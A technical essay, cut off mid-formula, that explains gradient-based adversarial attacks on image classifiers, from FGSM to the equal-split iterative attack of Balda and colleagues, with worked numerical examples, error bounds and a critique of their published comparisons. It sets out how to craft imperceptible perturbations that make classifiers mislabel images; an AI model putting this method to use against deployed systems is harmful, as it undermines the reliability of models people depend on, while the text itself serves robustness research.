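# Adversarial attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one

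## How one linear approximation becomes an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label. To find the alteration, attackers usually compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, and move the image in that direction. Some attacks do this in a single step, while others divide the permitted change into many small steps and compute a new gradient before each one, because a gradient describes the model well only near the point where it was computed.

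In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups with independently using gradients to build adversarial examples against neural networks and simpler models in 2013. Both methods need white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradients. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but researchers make it to test whether a model can withstand the worst case, an attacker with full knowledge.

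### Scores, margin and budget

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K numbers, the class scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and outputs the class with the highest score. The label itself is no use to calculus, since it jumps from one class to another with nothing in between. The scores vary smoothly almost everywhere, so the attacker works with the margin function,

m(x) = f_c(x) − max f_l(x), with the maximum over all classes l other than c,

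where c is the correct class. A positive margin means a correct label. When the margin falls below zero, some wrong class has overtaken the right one.

The attacker adds a perturbation η, one number per pixel, and wants m(x + η) < 0. The attack also needs a second condition, because otherwise the attacker could swap in a different picture. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, require the margin of an "oracle classifier", which for images is the human eye, to stay above zero. Because nobody has a formula for the eye, they replace this condition with a limit on size, ‖η‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget.

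The norm ‖·‖ determines which changes the budget permits. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grey image of four pixels with brightness values (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.2. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives 0.2 in both norms. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can change all of them by the full amount, whereas under an ℓ2 budget a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the gap between the two norms grows with the number of pixels. On an image of 784 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25 and an ℓ2 norm of 7.

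Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard differences below 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use this limit to argue for ℓ∞. They reason that a sensible classifier should give two images the same label if no pixel differs by more than the sensor can register.

### The best step on a linear model

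The margin of a real network is too complicated to minimise exactly over all permitted perturbations. Near x, though, the attacker can replace it by its value and gradient at x, a move that mathematicians call linearisation:

m(x + η) ≈ m(x) + ηᵀ∇m(x).

The gradient g = ∇m(x) holds one slope per pixel, the rate at which the margin changes as that pixel brightens. The product ηᵀg is the sum of each pixel's change times its slope. Since m(x) does not depend on η, the attacker only has to make that sum as negative as the budget allows.

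Under an ℓ∞ budget each pixel is a problem of its own. Pixel i contributes ηᵢgᵢ, where ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and the lowest value it can contribute is −ε|gᵢ|. The attacker gets it by moving the pixel the full distance against its slope. Doing this everywhere gives

η = −ε · sign(∇m(x)),

and lowers the linearised margin by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, ε‖g‖₁. A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a huge slope, because under this norm moving it costs nothing extra.

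Under an ℓ2 budget the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does the work. It puts a floor under the product, ηᵀg ≥ −‖η‖₂‖g‖₂ ≥ −ε‖g‖₂, and the perturbation reaches the floor when it points exactly against the gradient:

η = −ε · ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂.

Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, a set of lecture slides, works through both cases line by line. They are two instances of one fact. Every norm has a dual norm, ‖g‖_*, defined as the largest value of aᵀg over all vectors a with ‖a‖ ≤ 1, and the lowest linearised margin within the budget is always m(x) − ε‖g‖_*. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For a general ℓp norm the dual is ℓq with q = p/(p − 1), and Balda and colleagues give a single formula for the minimiser,

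η = −ε · sign(g) ⊙ |g|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Setting q = 1 or q = 2 returns the two steps above.

Suppose the four-pixel image has margin 0.6 and gradient (4, −2, 2, −1). The absolute slopes sum to 9, and the gradient's Euclidean length is 5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the step is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted margin is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the attack should succeed. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 lowers the predicted margin by only 0.5, to 0.1, which leaves the label unchanged. If the ℓ2 budget is instead 0.2, the Euclidean length of the ℓ∞ step, the best perturbation is (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) and the predicted margin is −0.4. This perturbation lowers the margin more than the ℓ∞ step of the same length because it changes the pixel with the steepest slope most.

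The same numbers show when the linear model offers no solution at all. The predicted margin can fall below zero only if

ε‖∇m(x)‖_* > m(x),

so the smallest budget that works on paper is m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖_*. For the example that is 0.6/9, about 0.067 per pixel, in ℓ∞, and 0.6/5 = 0.12 in ℓ2. Below this threshold no perturbation satisfies both of the attacker's conditions. Balda and colleagues prove the condition and then get around it by giving up one demand: their attack keeps the budget and asks only for the lowest linearised margin, whether or not that is negative.

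They also suggest averaging the ratio over a test set to measure a classifier's robustness. Relying on that average alone seems risky, because the ratio becomes enormous wherever the gradient is close to zero, even if there is a steep drop a short distance from x. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, describe trained networks whose loss is so nonlinear around the training examples that gradient attacks are less effective at finding adversarial examples, even though they still exist.

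### The fast gradient sign method

The best-known one-step attack uses a different function in place of the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues linearised the training loss J(θ, x, y), the quantity that training pushes down, where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. The attacker wants the loss to go up, so the sign flips:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and propagates its gradient back to the pixels (training uses the gradient for the weights). The attacker then takes the sign of each entry, multiplies it by ε, and adds the result to the image. The attack requires one forward and one backward pass.

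The new pixel values must stay within the valid range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes clipping them to the range from 0 to 255, while notes from the University of Pennsylvania clip to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped sign step is still optimal for the linear model because each pixel remains a separate problem, with a shorter interval to move in. The ℓ2 step loses this optimality because the budget that clipping removes from one pixel could have gone to another. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this ℓ2 version of FGSM, ε∇J/‖∇J‖₂, "Fast Gradient L2".

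How different are the loss and the margin as targets? Take the usual cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and let the scores be the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities p_l. Then

∇J = −Σ p_l · ∇(f_c − f_l), summed over the wrong classes l.

With two classes, the loss gradient has only one term, so it points exactly opposite to the margin gradient and both attacks take the same step. With more classes, the loss gradient is a weighted sum over all the wrong classes, while the margin gradient includes only the runner-up. The steps can then differ, but they will be close when one wrong class holds most of the remaining probability.

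For a linear classifier with two classes, the linear approximation is exact. The margin is wᵀx + b and its gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the sign step is the most damaging perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this step on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of those attacked with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

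The sign step can change the score a lot because many small contributions add up. If the weights have average magnitude a and there are n pixels, the step moves the score by εan, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only ε. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by about ε‖w‖₂. With equal weights on 784 pixels, that is 1/28 of the shift from the sign step.

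With three or more classes, the margin of a linear classifier is the smallest of several linear functions, one for each wrong class. The runner-up at x may not be the easiest class to reach, so the exact attack computes the best step against each wrong class and keeps the one with the lowest resulting margin. An attacker who considers only the runner-up may miss the best step, but the predicted margin is never below the true margin, so if the prediction is negative, the true margin is too.

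Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them. On the full set of ten digits, at the same ε of 0.25, a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, they changed the label of a photograph with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. Neither of these 2014 networks had been trained to resist attacks.

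### What curvature does to the prediction

On a curved function the gradient changes along the way, and the attacker's forecast goes wrong by an amount that depends on how fast it changes. Suppose there is a constant β such that

‖∇m(x) − ∇m(y)‖_* ≤ β‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Then the error of the linearisation obeys

|m(x + η) − m(x) − ηᵀ∇m(x)| ≤ (β/2)‖η‖² ≤ βε²/2.

*Convex Optimization* (2014), a monograph on optimisation algorithms, gives a short proof that does not require the function to be convex. A fraction t of the way along the straight line from x to x + η, the gradient has changed by at most βt‖η‖, so the slope along the line differs from its starting value by at most βt‖η‖². Integrating this bound from t = 0 to t = 1 limits the error of the linear approximation to ½β‖η‖².

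Doubling the step doubles the predicted gain, ε‖g‖_*, but quadruples the possible error. In the four-pixel example, let β be 100 in the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 0.1 the predicted margin is −0.3 with a possible error of 0.5, so the true margin lies between −0.8 and 0.2. At ε = 0.2 the predicted margin is −1.2, but the possible error is 2, so the true margin could be as high as 0.8, above the 0.6 the attacker started from. This worst case occurs if the margin along the sign direction is 0.6 − 9s + 50s², where s is the change per pixel. That function falls to about 0.2 at s = 0.09 and then rises, so the larger step overshoots the minimum and ends at 0.8.

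Curvature also splits the feasibility condition in two. The step is certain to succeed if ε‖g‖_* − βε²/2 exceeds m(x). If ε‖g‖_* + βε²/2 is less than m(x), no perturbation within the budget can succeed. (With several wrong classes, the second condition must hold for each class separately, because the runner-up may change as the input moves.) If m(x) falls between these two bounds, the gradient at x isn't enough to determine whether the step, or any other perturbation within the budget, will succeed. The range between the bounds widens with the square of the budget.

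Many networks have no finite β. Their units apply the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, an earlier paper, write a network's matrix of slopes as a product over its layers,

D⁽ᴸ⁾W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾,

where each W holds a layer's weights and each D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of that layer's units at the current input. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. So long as no unit switches, every D stays the same, the product is constant, and the scores (before any conversion into probabilities) are exactly linear in the pixels. The input space falls into regions, one for each pattern of on and off, and inside a region the attacker's forecast has no error whatever.

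All of the error comes from crossing into regions with different gradients. If a unit switches a fraction t of the way along the step η, the gradient changes by a vector Δ. This adds (1 − t)ηᵀΔ to the error, because the change applies only to the rest of the step. An earlier crossing therefore adds more error than a later one with the same Δ.

Suppose one hidden unit in the four-pixel example switches on once the first pixel has darkened by more than 0.05, and adds 15 · max(0, −η₁ − 0.05) to the margin. The unit is off at x, so the gradient there is still (4, −2, 2, −1). The linear approximation gives a margin of −0.3 after the full sign step at ε = 0.1, but the unit switches on halfway through the step and the true margin is 0.45. A different perturbation within the same budget, (−0.05, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), lowers the margin to −0.1 and changes the label. It stops the first pixel at the point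 where the unit switches on and changes the others by the full 0.1. Beyond that point, the margin's slope in the first pixel is −11 instead of 4, so darkening the pixel further raises the margin. The attacker can find this out only by computing a gradient beyond that point.

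## Splitting the budget into equal steps

The simplest way to use gradients from further along is to divide the budget into T equal steps. The first step follows the gradient at x, and each later step follows a new gradient computed at the point just reached. In the four-pixel example with the hidden unit, one sign step of 0.1 left the margin at 0.45, but three steps of 0.1/3 change the label. The first step lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.3. The second takes the first pixel past the point where the unit switches on, so the margin falls only to 0.25. Beyond that point the slope in the first pixel is −11, so the third step brightens that pixel again while the other three continue to their limits. The margin ends at about −0.03.

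Balda and colleagues give pseudocode for this procedure that works for any ℓp norm, and they call it "Algorithm 1-T" when they run it with T steps. "Equal-split attack" is a more descriptive name.

### The algorithm line by line

Written for the margin function, the attack is:

```
1   η_1 = 0
2   for t = 1, …, T:
3       a_t = η_t + r_t
4       s_t = the s with ‖s‖ ≤ ε/T that minimises sᵀ∇m(x + a_t)
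5       η_(t+1) = η_t + s_t
6   return η_(T+1)
```

Line 1 starts from the clean image. Line 3 chooses the anchor point, the place where the attacker will compute the next gradient. The vector r_t is an optional random shift, and with r_t = 0 the anchor is simply the point that the attack has reached so far. Line 4 is the linear problem of the one-step attack with a smaller radius, so the same closed-form solutions apply. Writing g_t for the gradient at the anchor, the step is

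s_t = −(ε/T) · sign(g_t) in ℓ∞, and s_t = −(ε/T) · g_t/‖g_t‖₂ in ℓ2.

Line 5 adds the step to the running total, and the loop repeats. The attack takes T forward and T backward passes through the network.

Balda and colleagues write line 4 as maximising a function L. For a classifier they set L to minus the margin, so the two versions agree. The attacker recomputes the margin at every anchor, so the attack turns towards a different wrong class if that class has become the runner-up since the last step.

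Balda and colleagues describe the loop as gradient ascent on L with a fixed number of steps of equal norm. Each step uses the same share of the budget even when the gradient is small, whereas ordinary gradient methods would take a shorter step. The loop doesn't stop when the label changes.

Like the one-step attack, line 4 only minimizes the predicted margin, so the loop never gets stuck. Balda Cañizares's dissertation, *Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), suggests keeping each step small enough that the stricter problem, which requires the label to change, stays feasible. This seems backwards, since a smaller radius makes that requirement harder to meet.

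Line 6 differs from the printed pseudocode, which returns η_T. Since η_1 is zero and each pass through the loop adds one step, η_T contains only T − 1 steps, and the last one goes unused. But a few pages later, Balda and colleagues describe Algorithm 1-T as a sum of T vectors of norm ε/T. Their earlier paper gives the same description, without pseudocode for the method. The dissertation reprints both the pseudocode and the conflicting description.

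When T = 1, the printed return line would give a perturbation of zero, leaving the image unchanged, yet Balda and colleagues report that their one-step attack does better than FGSM. The line is almost certainly a misprint for η_(T+1). Implementing it as printed leaves at least 1/T of the budget unused, which is half when T is 2.

### Why the total stays within the budget

The attack never checks the size of the total perturbation. It doesn't need to, because the triangle inequality, which holds for every norm, gives

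‖s_1 + … + s_T‖ ≤ ‖s_1‖ + … + ‖s_T‖ ≤ T · (ε/T) = ε.

Many iterative attacks need a projection after each step, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. The equal-split attack does not need one, because after t of its T steps the perturbation has norm at most tε/T, so it stays within the budget ε at every step. The pseudocode does not keep pixel values within the valid brightness range, but they can be clipped to it afterwards without exceeding the budget. Every clean pixel lies inside the range, so clipping never moves an altered pixel further from its clean value.

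The guarantee depends on the radius ε/T in line 4. Balda and colleagues also propose a variant that changes one small group of values per step, such as the three colour values of a single pixel, and they write its radius as ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this stays within the limit as long as every step picks a new group. If the attack chose the same group twice, its values could change by 2ε. They mention that the attacker may exclude groups already used, but with this radius the exclusion is needed to guarantee that the attack stays within the limit.

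The total has norm exactly ε only if the steps reinforce one another, and what that requires depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, any change of direction makes the total shorter than ε. If the attack spends half its budget in one direction and the other half at right angles to it, the total has length ε/√2, about 0.71ε. Under ℓ∞, each coordinate has a separate limit, which it reaches unless its slope changes sign between steps, whatever the other coordinates do.

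### How the prediction errors add up

Leave the random shift at zero for now. At step t the linear model predicts that the margin will change by s_tᵀg_t, which equals −(ε/T)‖g_t‖_*. For a full step of size ε on a function with curvature constant β, the error of such a prediction was at most βε²/2. The same bound applies to the shorter step with ε/T in place of ε, so each prediction is wrong by at most (β/2)(ε/T)². The attack makes T of these predictions. Even if every error has the same sign, they add up to no more than

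T · (β/2)(ε/T)² = βε²/(2T).

The final margin therefore lies within βε²/(2T) of

m(x) − (ε/T)(‖g_1‖_* + … + ‖g_T‖_*).

Splitting the budget into T equal steps divides the possible error in each step by T², because that error scales with the square of the step length. The total possible error over all T steps is therefore 1/T of what it would be for a single step. Ten steps cut it to a tenth but require ten times as many gradients.

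Accurate predictions matter to the attacker because they guarantee progress. A step certainly lowers the margin if its predicted gain, (ε/T)‖g_t‖_*, is larger than its possible error, and this holds whenever

‖g_t‖_* > βε/(2T).

With a single step (T = 1), the gradient at x may be smaller than the threshold, and the step may then overshoot and raise the margin. As the number of steps T grows, the threshold approaches zero, so every step lowers the margin except where the function is almost flat.

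An attacker who takes one step can compute the predicted margin from the gradient at x before moving. With T steps, the attacker can't tell from that gradient how low the margin will go, because the gradients g_2 to g_T are unknown until the attack reaches the points where it computes them.

Networks of ReLU units have no finite β, and for them the sum of the errors need not shrink as T grows. In the four-pixel example with the hidden unit, when T is large, the first pixel darkens until it has changed by 0.05 and the unit switches on. The pixel then moves back and forth across the switching point for the rest of the attack. Each of these steps has a predicted gain, but a step out and back leaves the pixel where it was. There are about T/2 such steps of length 0.1/T, half with a slope of 4 and half with a slope of 11, so the false gains add up to about 0.375 however large T is. The attack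 still chooses a good perturbation even though it forecasts the margin poorly. The first pixel ends near −0.05 and the others at their limits, where the margin is −0.1, the lowest value that the budget allows.

### An example with two coordinates

The opposite case, accurate predictions that lead to an inferior point, needs only two coordinates. Take an ℓ∞ budget of 1, start at the origin, and let the margin be

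m(u, v) = 1.2 − u + 0.3v − 1.6uv.

The gradient is (−1 − 1.6v, 0.3 − 1.6u). The product uv makes the slope in each coordinate depend on the other coordinate. Raising v increases the margin when u is below 0.1875 and decreases it when u is above 0.1875. The function is smooth, with β = 3.2 in the ℓ∞ norm, because each of the two slopes changes by at most 1.6d if neither coordinate moves by more than d.

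The table follows the attack with one, two and four steps.

| T | Step | Starting point | Gradient | Move | Predicted margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0.3) | (1, −1) | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0.3) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.2, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0.3) | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.875 | 0.975 |
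| 4 | 2 | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.6, −0.1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3 | (0.5, 0) | (−1, −0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 4 | (0.75, 0.25) | (−1.4, −0.9) | (0.25, 0.25) | −0.35 | −0.45 |

If the attacker follows the gradient at the origin in a single step, raising u and lowering v to reach (1, −1), the margin rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The linear model predicts a successful attack, with a margin of −0.1, but the product term adds 1.6 at that point. This error equals the upper bound βε²/2.

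With two steps, the attacker discovers the mistake halfway, at (0.5, −0.5), where the slope in v has become negative. The second step therefore raises v again, and the attack ends at (1, 0). The margin there is only 0.2, but the label is still correct. The two predictions are off by 0.4 in opposite directions, and the errors happen to cancel.

With four steps, the attack corrects its direction after using only a quarter of the budget. It goes through (0.25, −0.25), (0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0.25) to (1, 0.5), where the margin is −0.45 and the classifier gives the wrong label. Each prediction is now off by 0.1, and the signed errors add up to 0.2, half of the 0.4 that the bound βε²/(2T) allows. With the misprinted return line, the attack would fail because it would return η_4, the point (0.75, 0.25), where the margin is 0.225 and the label is still correct.

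As T grows without limit, the attack approaches one that recomputes the gradient continuously. Both coordinates move at the same speed. From the origin, u rises and v falls until u reaches 0.1875, where the slope in v changes sign. From that point, (0.1875, −0.1875), both coordinates rise until u reaches 1. By then v has risen by 0.8125 to 0.625. The margin at (1, 0.625) is −0.6125.

The prediction errors vanish in this limit, but the attack still misses the best point. The margin is linear in each of u and v when the other is fixed, so its minimum over the square is at a corner. The lowest corner is (1, 1), where the margin is −1.1.

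Adding steps doesn't always improve the result on the way to the limit either. Five steps end at (1, 0.6) with a margin of −0.58, but six end at (1, 0.33) with a margin of −0.23. With steps of 0.2, u passes the threshold of 0.1875 after the first step, so v reverses direction on the second. With steps of one sixth, u is only at 0.167 after the first step, so v takes a second step in the wrong direction. Every T from 3 upwards changes the label, and none gives a margin below the limit of −0.6125.

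### Wasted budget

The attack falls short because v starts by moving down. At the origin this is the correct choice given only the local slope, and for very small steps it does lower the margin. It becomes a mistake once u has grown, and v must then use part of its budget to move back up. With four steps, v moves down once and up three times, so it travels a total distance of 1 but ends only 0.5 from where it started. In general, under an ℓ∞ budget, a coordinate that takes k of its T steps in the wrong direction ends 2kε/T short of its limit, because each wrong step needs another step to undo it. In the limit of many steps, v moves down 0.1875 and uses another 0.1875 to return to its starting point, so it ends at 0.625.

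The attack cannot recover this distance because its step length is fixed at ε/T and u has used every step to reach its limit. Iterative sign attacks that take larger steps and clip each coordinate at its limit let a coordinate that first moved in the wrong direction make up the lost distance.

The error bound limits the gap between the predicted and the true margin along the path the attack takes, but a different path may end at a lower margin. The attack is greedy. At each anchor it picks the step with the largest immediate gain and ignores how that step will change the slopes further on. On the straight path from the origin to (1, 1), the margin at distance s is 1.2 − 0.7s − 1.6s². This path begins with a slope of −0.7, while the greedy path begins with −1.3, so the gradient at the origin gives the attacker no reason to choose the straight path. The greedy path has the lower margin until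 s = 0.1875, where the two are equal, and the straight path has the lower margin from there to the end.

An attack can also revise its earlier steps if each new problem includes the whole perturbation. *Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) describes one such attack, taken from Beuzeville and colleagues (2021). It too solves a linearised problem, and so takes small steps and recomputes after each one, but it has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier choose a target class. At each step, the attacker computes the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of all the class scores. The attacker then finds the correction δ that minimises the total ‖Δx + δ‖₂, where Δx is the perturbation so far, subject to two constraints: the linear model must rank the target class first, and the pixels must stay in the valid range. The attacker adds a small multiple of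 δ to Δx and recomputes the Jacobian.

This attack minimises the length of the total perturbation, so δ can cancel earlier movement that no longer helps. The equal-split attack cannot do this because the problem in line 4 contains only the current gradient and a radius, so s_t would be the same whatever route had led to that anchor.

### Moving the anchor at random

The remaining ingredient is the shift r_t in line 3. Balda Cañizares calls it dithering. Before each step the attacker may draw a random vector of norm at most ε̃_t and compute the gradient at η_t + r_t. The linear model around this shifted anchor is

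m(x + η) ≈ m(x + a_t) + (η − a_t)ᵀ∇m(x + a_t),

and the terms that don't contain η have no influence on which η is best. The linear problem therefore keeps its form and its closed-form solution, with a gradient from a different place. Line 5 adds the step to η_t and discards r_t, so the shift uses none of the budget and the triangle inequality holds as before.

Sometimes the attack cannot start without a shift. Balda and colleagues also attack regression networks, whose output is a set of numbers, such as the colours for a grey photograph. The attacker tries to maximise the output's distance from the true answer y, measured by ‖f(x + η) − y‖₂². Since the true colours are usually unknown, the attacker replaces y with the network's own output f(x). The distance is then zero at η = 0. This is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero. The linear model therefore has the same value in every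 direction, and the formula for the ℓ2 step divides zero by zero.

A small random shift r gives the attacker a nonzero gradient to follow. Near x the output changes by about Jr, where J is the Jacobian of f, and the gradient of the squared distance at the shifted anchor is about 2JᵀJr. Multiplying by JᵀJ stretches r most in the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Suppose there are two inputs, the first moves the output three times as strongly as the second, and JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. If r points halfway between the two axes, the gradient is proportional to (9, 1). An ℓ2 step of length ε in that direction changes the output by a squared distance of 8.9ε², close to the maximum of 9ε², while a step of the same length along r would give 5ε². One shift at the start is enough because after the first step η_t is no longer zero, and the gradient there is generally nonzero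 without another shift.

Balda and colleagues' reason for using random anchors with classifiers is that the anchors produce more diverse perturbations when developers train a network on attacked images. Random anchors can also help the attack succeed when the gradient at the origin is misleading, as the two-coordinate example shows.

Suppose the attacker draws the first anchor uniformly from the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, then takes four steps with no further shifts. The first step raises v if the anchor's u exceeds 0.1875, and it raises u if the anchor's v exceeds −0.625. Both happen about 33% of the time, and the attack then goes straight to the best corner, where the margin is −1.1. In 48% of cases the first step is the same as without the shift, and the attack ends at a margin of −0.45. In the remaining 19% it first moves u the wrong way and fails to change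 the label. A single random run is therefore less reliable than the run without a shift, which always succeeds here. But the attacker can compare the results of several runs, and ten runs have about a 98% chance of finding the best corner.

A shifted anchor makes the predictions less accurate, since the gradient no longer belongs to the point from which the step departs. The slope along the step can differ from the slope at the anchor by an additional βε̃_t per unit of distance, and each step has length ε/T. The bound on the total error becomes

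βε²/(2T) + (βε/T)(ε̃_1 + … + ε̃_T).

If only the first anchor moves, by up to ε, the bound is 3βε²/(2T), which still goes to zero as T grows. If every anchor moves by up to the same ε̃, the second term is βεε̃. Taking more steps does not reduce this term, so an attacker who shifts every anchor should keep the shifts small.

If the training loss replaces the margin, the same loop produces several gradient-sign attacks. One step without a shift is FGSM. Several steps of size ε/T without a shift are a special case of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size. Balda and colleagues obtain projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that starts from a random point, by setting ε̃_1 = ε and all later shifts to zero.

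The loop above matches PGD only loosely, because the two use randomness differently. In their earlier paper, Balda and colleagues describe PGD as choosing its initial point at random near x. The perturbation of an attack that starts there includes the random displacement. This displacement may use up the whole budget in some coordinates before the first gradient step, so PGD needs a projection to stay within the limit. In the loop above, the random vector determines only where the attacker computes the first gradient, and the perturbation starts from zero.

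## The equal split tested on image classifiers and regression networks

Balda and colleagues tested the equal-split attack on four image classifiers, two autoencoders and a network that colours greyscale photographs. They published the results in a preprint in December 2018 and in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2019.

Two of the classifiers recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. One is a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units, and the other is LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. The remaining two, which sort the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, are Network in Network, a convolutional design from 2013, and a 40-layer DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. Balda and colleagues don't mention adversarial training (training on attacked images) for any of the four.

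They measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that an attack makes the network misclassify, and plotted it against the ℓ∞ budget ε. Besides random noise of ±ε per pixel, they compared these attacks:

| Attack | Function it works on | Steps | Where it computes the first gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step margin attack | margin | 1 | clean image |
| Equal split | margin | 5 or 10 | not stated; the method allows a random shift |
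| Correct-class attack | score of the correct class | 1 | clean image |
| FGSM | cross-entropy loss | 1 | clean image |
| "PGD" | cross-entropy loss | several, number not stated | random point within ε |
| DeepFool | gap to one chosen class | up to 50 | clean image |

The iterative attacks fooled the networks more often than the one-step attacks did. Among the iterative attacks, the equal split beat DeepFool and PGD, and among the one-step attacks, the margin attack beat FGSM. Balda and colleagues show these results as curves and give no table of fooling ratios. They say the gap between iterative and one-step attacks is "not always significant", and give the fully connected network and Network in Network as examples.

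### Where one step was nearly as good

For the fully connected network, the robustness measurements suggest why. Balda and colleagues averaged the linear model's estimate of the smallest budget that works, m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₁, over the test images and compared the result with the average perturbation size DeepFool needed.

| Network | Test error | Linear estimate | DeepFool's perturbation | ε at which DeepFool fools over 99% |
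|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.9% | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 13.8% | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.2% | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The two averages are only roughly comparable, because each perturbation in the DeepFool average is divided by the image's largest pixel value. That value is usually close to 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so the division changes little. On the fully connected network, the linear estimate is 94% of the DeepFool average. The margin is apparently close to linear over that distance, so recomputing the gradient adds little.

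Network in Network doesn't fit this explanation, since its linear estimate is only a third of DeepFool's figure. One possible reason is that a sign attack uses only the signs of the slopes. If the slopes flatten on the way to the boundary but keep their signs, the linear model badly underestimates the budget needed, but the single step still moves every pixel in the right direction.

### Does the equal split beat PGD?

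The equal split differs from PGD in at least two ways: it takes the gradient of the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss, and it splits the budget equally across its steps. FGSM and the one-step margin attack differ only in the function whose gradient they take, and the margin attack did better. Using the margin therefore helped even without splitting the budget, and it may account for some or all of the equal split's lead over PGD. Running the equal split on the cross-entropy loss, or PGD on the margin, would separate the two effects, but Balda and colleagues report neither experiment.

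Another difficulty is that they define PGD as their own loop with only the first anchor shifted at random. Unlike in standard PGD, the random vector therefore never becomes part of the perturbation.

Taken literally, the preprint's "PGD" is itself an equal-split attack, with T steps of size ε/T and no projection. In that case the experiment doesn't compare equal steps with projected steps. It also puts PGD at a disadvantage, because PGD's first gradient comes from a point that may be far from the image. With ten steps, a pixel that the first step moves the wrong way reaches at most 0.8ε.

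The earlier conference paper by Balda and colleagues reports identical robustness figures for the same four networks, but its description of PGD is closer to the standard attack. That paper also tests PGD but claims to outperform only DeepFool. It isn't clear which version of PGD produced the curves in the later preprint, though the TensorFlow code they released with the conference paper might show which one they used. There seems to be no independent replication.

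I would not read much into the win over DeepFool either.

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and stops once it finds one, while the equal split uses its whole perturbation budget. To put DeepFool on the same plot, Balda and colleagues presumably counted an image as fooled at budget ε if DeepFool's perturbation fitted within ε. The equal split can compute a new attack for each budget, which gives it an advantage in a comparison at fixed budgets.

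The preprint's abstract describes the new attacks as comparable to existing ones, but the introduction to Balda Cañizares's dissertation claims that they "consistently outperform existing algorithms in tested scenarios". Both texts acknowledge that PGD may still be the better choice for adversarial training, since the best defence at the time used it.

It also matters which scores the margin compares. Balda and colleagues define the scores as class probabilities. If they attacked the probabilities, the correct-class attack would be FGSM under another name. With p_c for the probability of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

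∇J = −∇p_c / p_c,

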